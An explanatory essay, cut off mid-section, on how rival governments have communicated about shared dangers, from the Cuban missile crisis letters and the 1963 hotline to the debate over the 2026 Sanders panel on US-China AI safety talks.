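# How Rival States Have Talked About Shared Dangers, from the Cold War to US-China AI Talks

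## Why would enemies talk about a danger they share?

Governments that regarded each other as enemies have often kept talking about dangers that threatened them both, such as a nuclear war started by mistake, collisions between warships, weapons that a thief or a rogue officer could use, and epidemics. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of the early arrangements during the Cold War. India and Pakistan later built their own, as did the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 on a link for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Much of this practice dates from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two superpowers found that a letter between them could take half a day to arrive.

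### The letters of October 1962

American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine. For the next six days he and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained mostly by letter, and the American embassy in Moscow handled much of the traffic. Mullins (2013), in *Embassy Moscow*, quotes the ambassador, Foy Kohler, on a hectic week of translating, encoding and sending "a dozen major communications". (Washington had told Kohler's staff nothing about the missiles until the eve of Kennedy's speech.)

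During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter in which Khrushchev offered a way out took about eleven and a half hours to get from the U.S. embassy in Moscow to the White House. A messenger brought it to the embassy on 26 October at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy sent its translation as a telegram dated 7 p.m. Moscow time. According to the notes in the Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the first section reached the State Department at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m. The telegram, which contains the text of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. If the hour on the telegram marks the end of the translating, translation took a little over two hours, and coding and transmission took most of the rest.

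By the next afternoon Khrushchev had made public a second letter, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's military chiefs were recommending a major air strike on Cuba in two days, on Monday 29 October, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once, with an invasion a week later. According to the Department of State volume, Kennedy worried at that Saturday's meeting that if his reply left out Turkey, Khrushchev would write back and put it in again, and the Americans would lose twenty-four hours while work on the missile sites continued.

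Meanwhile, things happened that neither leader had intended. An American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. A local Soviet officer shot down another U-2 over Cuba, against Moscow's wishes. Either event could have been mistaken for a deliberate step towards war, and the two leaders had no direct line they could use to explain what had happened.

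During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev improvised. Kennedy's staff gave his reply of 27 October to both the Soviet embassy in Washington and the press. Khrushchev broadcast his answer on 28 October, and Kennedy (1962) responded to the broadcast in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* before the official text had reached him. Broadcasting was fast but public, which made it a poor way to discuss a concession. The president's brother Robert therefore conveyed the promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Washington insisted that Moscow keep it secret.

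Private intermediaries had a different weakness, since their authority was hard to judge. On 26 October Alexander Fomin, the chief Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, asked the television reporter John Scali to lunch and suggested a deal: the missiles would leave under United Nations inspection if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev's long letter arrived that evening. Kennedy's advisers had no way to tell how much authority Fomin had, and they took the two messages for one coordinated offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts that Fomin was acting on his own initiative and that the timing was a coincidence. The mistake seems to have done no harm, since the letter pointed toward a similar deal.

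Two months later the United States gave an international disarmament committee a working paper titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline to that paper.

### What the two sides can agree to do

A **shared risk** is a danger that would harm both rivals and that neither can remove alone. The stray U-2 posed such a risk. Kennedy could order his pilots to keep away from Soviet airspace, but he could not control how Soviet commanders would interpret a plane that got lost. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists risks that no single actor can manage as one reason rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Other reasons it lists, including reducing uncertainty about each other and sharing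 the cost of expensive projects, don't require a common danger.

**Official talks**, which diplomats call Track I, are between people who represent their governments. **Unofficial talks**, or Track II, are between scientists, former officials or other experts who cannot commit their governments to anything. This lets them try out ideas without anyone having to endorse them, but it also means their listeners cannot rely on what they say. The lunch with Scali caused confusion because an unofficial conversation looked official.

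Governments can also agree on very different things. Arms limitation restricts the weapons themselves: their number, their type, where a state may put them. A **confidence-building measure** leaves the weapons alone. It is an agreed practice, such as giving notice of a missile test, that makes each side's conduct easier to read. Much of this practice consists of **notifications**, messages in an agreed form that tell the other side of an event before it happens or soon after. A **hotline** is a standing, direct communication link between two governments or militaries, kept for emergencies. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came close to inventing a notification on 26 October, when the Americans were considering night reconnaissance flights with flares over Cuba. He suggested telling the Cubans and the Soviets beforehand, to avoid a reaction. (Kennedy postponed the flights.)

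States can agree to this sort of communication much more easily than to limits on weapons, because they don't have to give up or count any weapons. The drawback is that a state that agrees to announce its missile tests still keeps its missiles.

**Verification** means checking, by inspection, sensors or data, that the other side does what it promised, and it takes a lot of work. While Khrushchev's letter was on its way, the State Department was sending its diplomats at the United Nations a scheme for freezing the situation in Cuba, which needed close to 500 people to watch ports, airfields and missile sites. Every two hours, day and night, observers would report that all was well, and a missing report would immediately bring American surveillance of the site. In the same telegram, the department said there was only a remote chance that Moscow would permit real inspection of its missile sites.

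### Schelling and Halperin's argument

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, had set out the theory shortly before the crisis, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Its central claim was that potential enemies have a common interest in how both of them arrange their armed forces. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that this claim was bolder than it now sounds. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. But Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict, at a time when memories of McCarthyism were fresh and such talk could sound "soft on Communism".

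In a 1960 essay, reprinted as Schelling (2005), Schelling described an unexplored area of military collaboration with potential enemies, beyond the traditional subject of disarmament. His 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* uses game theory to explain the reason for such collaboration. Both sides can lose a war, so war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. Both can therefore gain from making war less likely, keeping it limited if it comes, or spending less on preparing for it. Schelling thought it was unclear whether any of this meant fewer weapons.

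Schelling worried most about the mechanism he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 100 if the enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if there is peace. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the state loses 100 × *p* on average by waiting and 60 for certain by striking. Once *p* passes 60%, striking brings the smaller expected loss, even for a government that would much rather have peace. The enemy can see the state preparing to strike, and so raises its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

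According to Jervis, governments can influence both the advantage of striking first and how likely each side thinks war is. Weapons policy affects the advantage. If both sides' missiles are hard to destroy, a first strike saves little. If striking first would mean a loss of 90 instead of 60, for example, the state should wait unless it is more than 90% sure of an attack. Communication leaves that threshold unchanged but affects *p*, the state's estimate of the chance of attack. This seems to be the clearest way to distinguish what talking about weapons can do from what limiting them can do.

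Schelling also wanted enemies to be able to communicate if prevention failed and war began, for two reasons that don't depend on goodwill. Miller quotes him as saying that a limited war needs limits both sides understand, and that somebody has to stop an unintended war, which is hard without a way to talk to the enemy.

The main objection to Schelling and Halperin's theory is that it treats the two sides as interchangeable, each frightened of the other. Jervis contrasts it with the older view that wars come from aggressive states and are prevented by threatening those states credibly. On one reading, threats and insecurity produced the war of 1914, but British conciliation produced the war of 1939. People who fear another 1914 will want more reassurance, while those who fear another 1939 will want more threats, and a government often cannot deliver both. Jervis answers that even a highly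 aggressive state can blunder into a war it does not want, so some room for cooperation remains, though less. He also attributes the arms control breakthroughs under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, mostly to change inside the Soviet Union and much less to clever ideas or the balance of power.

Two enemies who would both lose a war seem to have something to talk about, whatever they think of each other, but this does not mean that either should believe what the other says.

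### When an enemy's words carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows some fact says whatever it likes to a receiver who doesn't know it, and the receiver then acts. They showed that the receiver can learn from the message only as far as the two sides' interests overlap.

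Their simplest case translates easily into a dispute over an island. Let the hidden fact be how far one government would go to keep the island, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The rival wants to concede just as much as that resolve warrants. The first government wants a bit more than that, by a fixed amount *b*. If *b* is zero, it can state its resolve exactly and its rival can believe it. If *b* is 0.1, exact statements are worthless, because the government would always shade them upwards, and at most two messages survive: "our resolve is below 0.3" and "our resolve is above 0.3". Once *b* reaches 0.25 no message tells the rival anything. (Mutual disbelief is also stable at every value of *b*, including zero. If nobody listens there is no reason to speak truthfully, and so overlapping interests make honest talk possible without guaranteeing it.)

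Much of what Moscow told Washington in 1962 fits this rather well. The two sides' interests were flatly opposed on whether missiles were going to Cuba, and Soviet assurances about it were worthless as evidence. Khrushchev made a point of telling Ambassador Kohler that a port the Soviets were building in Havana was only a fishing port. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet embassy official who carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, passed on assurances that no offensive weapons would go to the island. The editors' note to Dobrynin (1962), a cable home from the Soviet ambassador, records that the Kennedys concluded Moscow had used Bolshakov to mislead them, and that this ended the channel. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's motives and discounts the message accordingly, but the Kennedys apparently learned to do so only by being deceived.

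Both sides had an interest in avoiding nuclear war, though, so Khrushchev's words on that subject deserved more weight. When he wrote that only "lunatics or suicides" would attack the United States and bring the same destruction on themselves, any sane Soviet leader had reason to mean it. One letter could contain both worthless statements, such as the claim that the weapons in Cuba were purely defensive, and believable ones. The reader had to sort them by asking what the writer stood to gain from a lie.

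A government that wants its rival to believe more than this has to send a costly signal, meaning it must do something that a liar would be unwilling to do. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, applied the idea to mistrustful states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A state that wants only security can make a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed, while a state preparing to attack would be giving up something it needs. If the concession is large enough that an attacker would refuse to make it, but small enough that an honest state would accept the risk, the rival can tell which kind of state made it. Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War, when Gorbachev made real military concessions as well as speeches.

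Signals of this kind are harder to design than to define. By 25 October Soviet ships bound for Cuba were turning round. This was an act that American forces could watch, and it meant that Moscow gave up delivering whatever was on board. But in a note that day the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, still judged that the Soviets were playing for time and hoped to keep the missiles already on the island. He had a point, because Moscow would have turned its ships back whether it wanted to get out of the crisis or to finish its missile sites undisturbed, so even this sacrifice did not show which it wanted.

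### A false alarm in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a telephone call can help. Two rivals are in a crisis, and one thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is about to attack. Its warning sensor fires in 95% of attacks and, through a fault or misreading, in 2% of quiet periods. The sensor fires, and the rival telephones to say there has been a mistake.

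Innocent rivals, let us say, explain themselves convincingly 90% of the time. Attackers, who have every reason to prepare a good story, manage it 30% of the time. Now suppose instead that the explanation comes with something the listener can check, such as a data feed or an observer already at the launch site, and that attackers can fake this only 5% of the time. It is easiest to count cases in 10,000 such crises:

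| | Attacks | Quiet periods | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| The sensor fires | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| The sensor fires and the rival explains convincingly by phone | 285 | 162 | 64% |
| The sensor fires and the rival gives a convincing explanation that can be checked | about 48 | 162 | 23% |

The same sum in odds shows where the difference comes from. The alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. The unchecked call multiplies them by 0.30/0.90, which only cuts them to a third. The checked explanation multiplies them by 0.05/0.90 and cuts them to an eighteenth. (This assumes that whatever fooled the sensor has no bearing on how well the rival explains itself.)

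The state in the earlier example strikes once it is more than 60% sure of an attack, so the alarm, which puts its estimate at 84%, is enough to start a war. The telephone call lowers the estimate to 64%, still above the threshold, while the checked explanation lowers it to 23%. A drop from 30% to 25% in the attackers' success rate would close the gap between 64% and 60%, so that result is fragile. The gap between 64% and 23% is much sturdier and comes entirely from how hard the explanation is to fake. If attackers could explain themselves as well as innocent rivals do, the estimate would stay at 84%, however good the line. A line therefore helps little in a crisis unless it carries something the listener can check.

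Calling is also risky for an innocent rival. On these numbers, it explains itself badly one time in ten, because the official on duty is confused or does not yet know what happened. Attackers explain themselves badly far more often, so a bad explanation raises the estimated probability of an attack from 84% to about 97%.

The result depends heavily on how frightened the two sides were to begin with. If the starting chance of attack is 1% instead of 10%, the alarm raises it only to about 32%, and an ordinary unchecked call brings it down to 14%. A telephone may therefore be enough in calm times. After weeks of mounting suspicion, words alone stop working, and it is late to start arranging anything better, because both sides must first agree on what an observer may see, which data they will share, or what form a notice of a missile launch will take. The American plan for Cuba, with its 500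 people and reports every two hours, was a sensible way to provide information that could be checked, but it was drawn up only three days before the proposed date of the air strike.

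## What does it mean to call talks with an adversary illegitimate?

Rivals can best arrange how to warn each other when times are calm, but people at home may object to their talking at all. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, faced such objections in April 2026, when he invited two Chinese experts to a public discussion of AI at the U.S. Capitol. His critics made several distinct complaints, and testing each one requires different evidence.

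### The Sanders panel

The discussion took place on the evening of 29 April, lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Xue also chairs a national AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, so he was more than a private scholar.

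The conversation was general. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called the US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and suggested that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests coincide, such as safety standards. Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) from causing a catastrophe.

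Critics attacked the event before it took place. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a post in which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. This is a serious argument, because whoever writes the safety rules for a technology can write them to suit its own companies and form of government, and talks about the technology's dangers are a good opportunity to start. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitation to scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), and the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy".

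Others had narrower complaints. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, wrote in an X post quoted in The Guardian's *Bernie Sanders Urges International Cooperation to Halt AI's 'Runaway Train'* (2026) that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, though he thought them overstated, but objected to working through them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan complained in a post quoted by Fox News (2026) that China did not reciprocate. Beijing had just blocked the American company Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion and had stopped the founders from leaving the country during its review, so he saw no reason to give Chinese experts "a seat at the table" in Washington. Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that "platforming"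 an adversary's representatives was bad enough by itself, and that many people thought it legitimised China's plans for AI.

Sanders answered by pointing to Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. He told reporters that if the president could sit down with Xi Jinping, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". This is a good reply to Grogan, since a president's visit confers far more standing than a video call with a senator. It is weaker on the question of whom Sanders and his guests represented, because Trump can make commitments for the United States and they could not.

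On 14 May, two weeks after the panel, Bessent himself said that the American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead in AI. These discussions began the government talks that led to the September agreement. So Bessent can hardly have thought that talking to China about AI was wrong in itself. He seems to have objected to who was talking, and perhaps to what they might give away.

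Senators' views of the government's plan also crossed party lines. Semafor reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration because he thought the two leading AI powers needed some agreed parameters. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, thought the two most powerful countries should always have some baseline relationship but wanted to see the details.

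### Unlawful, flattering, immoral, unauthorised or unwise

When people call talks illegitimate, they may mean that the talks break the law or that the negotiators have no mandate. They may mean that the talks give a hostile regime a standing it does not deserve, or that it is immoral to deal with such a regime at all, which is often what people mean by "appeasement". Or they may mean that the talks are unwise because the rival will steal secrets, break its promises or extract concessions.

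The moral claim does not depend much on history. Jack Butler, in a Wall Street Journal column that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reproduces, points out that the Chinese government uses its most advanced technology to repress minorities. Someone who thinks this makes any dealing with Beijing wrong will not change their mind on learning that an earlier conversation prevented a war. Their position is consistent if they also condemn Trump's summit and, probably, negotiations to free prisoners. Most people who use the word "appeasement" seem to have a narrower objection, to the concessions made in talks. Britain and France appeased Hitler at Munich in 1938 by giving him part of Czechoslovakia, not by meeting him. Judging that objection requires asking what each side gave up.

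The claim about mandate is clearly true of the Sanders panel, since none of the five speakers could commit a government to anything. This need not be a fault, because unofficial talks are meant to work that way. It becomes one when the other side mistakes private views for an offer, or when a foreign government plays a country's citizens off against its leaders. Senators made a similar complaint in 1961 about Pugwash, a series of conferences of Western and Soviet scientists. Speakers can prevent some of the confusion by saying plainly whom they represent. Senator George McGovern did this in Cuba in 1975, when he told officials that he had no authority to negotiate and had come "to listen and learn".

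Whether talks are unwise depends on their consequences, which can differ from one conversation to the next. Blumenthal's worry about theft resembles what the congressional Cox Report alleged in 1999 about American nuclear secrets. Anybody could watch the Sanders panel, so it gave a thief nothing to take. A closed meeting of engineers would be more dangerous, and how dangerous would depend on the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries could usefully discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. It would forbid them to explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data or to share specialised knowledge in fields like biology. It also wants the US government to consult AI companies so that officials don't give away secrets by accident.

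Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the fullest case that China would cheat. They argue that an agreement to limit AI would bind American companies, because American courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China would gain from anything that slowed both countries down, because it is behind in the best models and in the hardware to run them. In their view, inspectors could do little about cheating, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change in what a country owns. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet record on arms treaties.

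This argument against binding limits does not apply very well to an agreement to warn each other about accidents. Such an agreement does not require a state to hold back any research, so the state gains little by secretly breaking it, although it could still send a false warning or none. Dodge and Hochberg assume that Beijing will take part in controls only if it expects a comparative advantage. That is less plausible for a shared risk, since a government may care about avoiding a disaster even if its rival avoids it too.

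Critics can answer that talks about safety turn into talks about limits. Sanders gave them some reason to think so in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He cited the nuclear negotiations between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as his model and asked Trump and Xi for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg's objections apply fully to that treaty, but much less to his other request, that scientists from both countries share technical information and work out which kinds of AI behaviour are dangerous. The main worry about that request is theft.

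### Is it against the law?

American critics of private diplomacy usually cite the Logan Act. George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, sailed to France in June 1798 to try to settle a conflict that had brought the two countries close to war. The French government received him warmly, lifted its embargo on American ships and freed captured sailors. President John Adams, whose own envoys had failed, asked Congress to act against private individuals who interfered in public affairs with France, and Congress passed the Logan Act by the end of January 1799.

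The law applies to a US citizen who, without the government's authority, communicates with a foreign government or its agents. The U.S. Code's *Private correspondence with foreign governments* (2009) shows that the citizen must also have a particular intent: to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to "defeat the measures of the United States". The maximum prison term is three years. (The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015) prints the text without the words about intent to influence, which makes the offence look much broader than it is.)

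Prosecutors have hardly ever used the Logan Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) counts two indictments and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer, Francis Flournoy, for a newspaper article proposing a separate western nation allied to France, and in 1853 the authorities arrested Jonas Levy over a letter to the president of Mexico. Both cases were dropped. Constitutional doubts are probably one reason there have been no more. The act punishes speech for its content, which American courts rarely allow, and a federal judge wrote in 1964 that its words "defeat" and "measures" were too vague. The same judge refused to treat the law as having lapsed through disuse, quoting Shakespeare: "The law hath not been dead, though it hath slept." The State Department has occasionally enforced the prohibition by suspending passports.

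For decades, politicians have accused one another of violating the Logan Act, though nobody has gone to prison for it. Reagan accused Jesse Jackson, who travelled to Syria, Cuba and Nicaragua while running for president in 1984. Critics accused 47 senators who wrote to Iran's leaders in 2015 about a nuclear deal that President Obama was still negotiating. Senator Bob Dole gave the best defence of the act in 1980, when he said that it protects the president's position as the country's "sole representative" abroad.

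A more direct precedent for members of Congress came after Senators George McGovern and John Sparkman visited Cuba. The State Department concluded that nothing in the Logan Act appeared to stop legislators from holding discussions with foreign officials as part of their duties. The Congressional Research Service points out that the department was judging what these two senators had done, not announcing a general exemption. In 1976 the department was also asked about Richard Nixon, who had travelled to China as a private citizen after leaving office. It knew of no reason to think he had the intent that the act forbids.

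The Sanders panel looks safer from prosecution than most of these cases. It was a public discussion of a danger to everyone, and no one seems to have been trying to settle a "dispute or controversy" between the two countries. The charge isn't absurd, because Sanders did want to change what the Chinese government does about AI, and Xue's committee post might make him an agent of that government. But a prosecutor would have to overcome the statute's wording, its constitutional problems and two centuries of disuse.

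The Wolf Amendment of 2011 is a much more effective law. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, put it in the spending bill that covers NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Neither agency may spend money "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies, and NASA may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has renewed the restriction ever since, with an exception for activities that the agency certifies to Congress beforehand pose no risk to technology or security.

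The executive branch and Congress immediately disagreed over the restriction. Despite it, the science office took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department's *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* defended the office that September, arguing that most or all of the activities belonged to the president's exclusive power to conduct diplomacy. Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded in *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) that the office had violated the restriction and therefore the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not given them.

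The word "bilaterally" narrows the law considerably. In 2013 the organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA research centre in California turned away Chinese applicants, and some American astronomers threatened to boycott it. Wolf then wrote to NASA that his amendment did not cover multilateral meetings, and the agency reversed the decision. In 2021, when both countries had spacecraft orbiting Mars, NASA exchanged orbital data with the Chinese space agency to reduce the risk of a collision. The law did not prevent the two agencies from dealing with this small but clear example of a shared risk.

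Still, the amendment discourages much more contact than it forbids. According to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, it has in practice stalled any talks about cooperation between the two space agencies. Dean Cheng, a specialist on China's space programme, defended it in that debate, saying the Chinese military is entangled even with civilian space science. He added that China, unlike the Soviet Union, does not value transparency, so the friendly Soviet-American missions of the Cold War prove little. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that export controls already protect American technology, and that the amendment rules out small, gradual steps because even a minor project now needs a major change of policy.

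Congress can therefore make some talks unlawful, as it did with the Wolf Amendment. But the amendment does not cover the Senate, universities or the Treasury, so it did not block Sanders or Bessent.

### Fifteen years of talks without recognition

The fear that talks confer status is strongest when one government denies that the other has any right to exist. The United States took that position towards the People's Republic of China for three decades after the communist victory of 1949. **Diplomatic recognition** is the formal acceptance of a government as the lawful representative of its state, and Washington gave it to the Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan. American and Chinese soldiers had fought each other in Korea until 1953. Yet their ambassadors met 136 times between August 1955 and February 1970, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw.

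Washington took some care over how the talks looked. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, declared before the first meeting that they did not imply recognition. The talks opened between U. Alexis Johnson, the American ambassador to Czechoslovakia, and Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador to Poland, so neither government had to receive the other's envoy. At a typical meeting, each ambassador read a statement his government had approved, listened to a translation of the other's, replied within his instructions and agreed on a date for the next meeting. After 1958 the ambassadors met in a small palace provided by the Polish government, and the Americans assumed their hosts were eavesdropping.

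The talks produced their only formal agreement within six weeks, in September 1955, when the two ambassadors announced that civilians who wished to go home could do so. Because of the dispute over status, the two governments issued parallel declarations instead of signing a joint one, though the American text used the name "People's Republic of China". China let a number of Americans leave but kept others whom it had convicted of spying, including John Downey, a CIA officer who was not released until 1973. As the talks began, the United States lifted its ban on the departure of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom it had suspected of communist sympathies. He went on to lead China's missile programme. For anyone worried about what talks give away, his departure is probably a greater concern than the protocol in Geneva.

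The ambassadors made no progress on Taiwan. The Americans wanted both sides to renounce the use of force there. The Chinese regarded the island as an internal matter and wanted American forces to leave, and neither side changed its position in fifteen years. The historian Steven Goldstein called his study of the talks *Dialogue of the Deaf?* (2001). The talks also didn't prevent a crisis. They had lapsed at the end of 1957, when Washington tried to replace Johnson with a lower-ranking diplomat and Beijing refused to accept one, and they resumed in September 1958 only after Chinese artillery had begun shelling Nationalist-held islands.

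That title deserves its question mark mainly because of one meeting in June 1962. China was weak after a terrible famine, and the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was preparing to invade the mainland. Beijing moved large forces to the coast opposite Taiwan. On 23 June the American ambassador in Warsaw, John Moors Cabot, told Wang that the United States did not intend to support a Nationalist attack under existing circumstances, and that Chiang had promised not to launch one without American consent. The crisis subsided, and Wang wrote in his memoirs that this assurance had greatly influenced decisions in Beijing.

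Beijing had reason to believe the message, even though Washington did not recognise its government. Washington clearly did not want Chiang to drag it into another war with China, so it had little reason to lie about this, whatever its views on communism. Chinese leaders could also partly check the message, because Chiang needed American ships and aircraft for a large invasion and the Chinese could watch for these. Four days after the meeting, Kennedy said publicly that he opposed the use of force in the area, so he would have lost more credibility if the message had been a deception. The ambassadors' talks had achieved almost nothing for years, but they gave the two governments a place and a procedure for communicating when they had something important to say.

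Beijing wanted status from the talks. It insisted on an ambassador and kept asking to raise the talks to the level of foreign ministers, which Dulles refused. But the United States withheld recognition throughout the 136 meetings and kept the People's Republic out of China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. It recognized the People's Republic in 1979, mostly because both governments had come to fear the Soviet Union. It seems that a government can talk to a regime for a long time without accepting it, as long as the government controls the rank of its envoys, the wording of its announcements and the publicity.

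Summits offer less control. Kim Jong Un had met no foreign head of state in his first six years as North Korea's leader. In June 2018 he stood beside Trump in Singapore, in front of rows of both countries' flags, and Trump promised to suspend American military exercises with South Korea. A second summit, in Hanoi, collapsed the following February, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The episode strongly supports Grogan's argument, although Kim had begun meeting the leaders of China and South Korea in the months before Singapore, so his new standing did not all come from Trump.

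### What researchers have measured

Political scientists have some evidence that meetings raise a leader's standing. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush, in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), studied 86 visits abroad by 15 leaders of nine countries and compared the answers of 32,456 people interviewed just before or just after a visitor arrived. Because the interview dates were unrelated to the visits, the two groups should otherwise be alike. People in the host country approved more of the visiting leader after the visit began, especially where the news media covered it, and in most cases the effect did not disappear immediately.

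Matt Malis and Alastair Smith studied a different kind of benefit in *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021). They found that foreign leaders who met the American president were less likely to lose office afterwards. This is harder to interpret because presidents prefer to meet leaders who look secure. Malis and Smith think this preference partly explains the benefit, since a leader's opponents at home can infer from the meeting that Washington expects him to last. Most leaders who meet an American president are not his country's enemies, and none of this research covers professors speaking by video link. But it does support Grogan to the extent that public, high-level meetings benefit the guest. Xue's institute put the panel on its website under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), so it evidently thought the location worth mentioning.

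Refusing to talk also has drawbacks. In *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010), Tara Maller argued that the United States loses information and influence when it closes or downgrades an embassy to punish a government. She also found that economic sanctions tended to work less well when the United States had cut diplomatic contact too. This may be partly because the United States breaks off relations with the most stubborn governments, which would have resisted sanctions anyway.

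The political risk a leader takes at home by talking to an enemy may depend on the leader's reputation. People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters trust a known hawk to make peace but suspect a dove of weakness. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) through survey experiments in which Americans read about an imaginary president dealing with a foreign rival. They randomly varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move, so they could attribute differences in approval to those changes. Hawks had an advantage whether the attempt at conciliation succeeded or failed. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk attempted it, and were more inclined to see him as a moderate.

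Reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary president is very different from seeing months of hostile headlines, and conciliation is harder for voters to accept than a conversation. Still, the result fits the events of spring 2026 rather well. Sanders, who already had a reputation for being soft on communist countries, was criticized for a public discussion that could not commit anyone to anything. When Bessent announced talks between the governments two weeks later, he presented them as something China wanted because America was ahead, and a Republican senator supported him. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI tries to win conservatives over to AI safety, had already recommended this approach, saying that Washington should talk to China about AI, but "from a position of strength".

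## Have hotlines between rival governments worked in crises?

Governments can defend an emergency hotline at home more easily than a summit. When the White House (1963) announced a hotline to Moscow, it called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" in arms control. Since then, the superpowers have used hotlines to send at least one useful warning, and India and Pakistan have used one to stop a round of fighting. But governments have also used hotlines to make threats, and have sometimes refused to answer when a rival called. No hotline is known to have clearly prevented a war on its own.

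### How the Moscow link worked

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962 and Moscow submitted a draft treaty in June, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviets accepted a new American proposal on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. Miller calls the memorandum their first bilateral arms control agreement.

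The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep its end of the hotline working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leader to reply.

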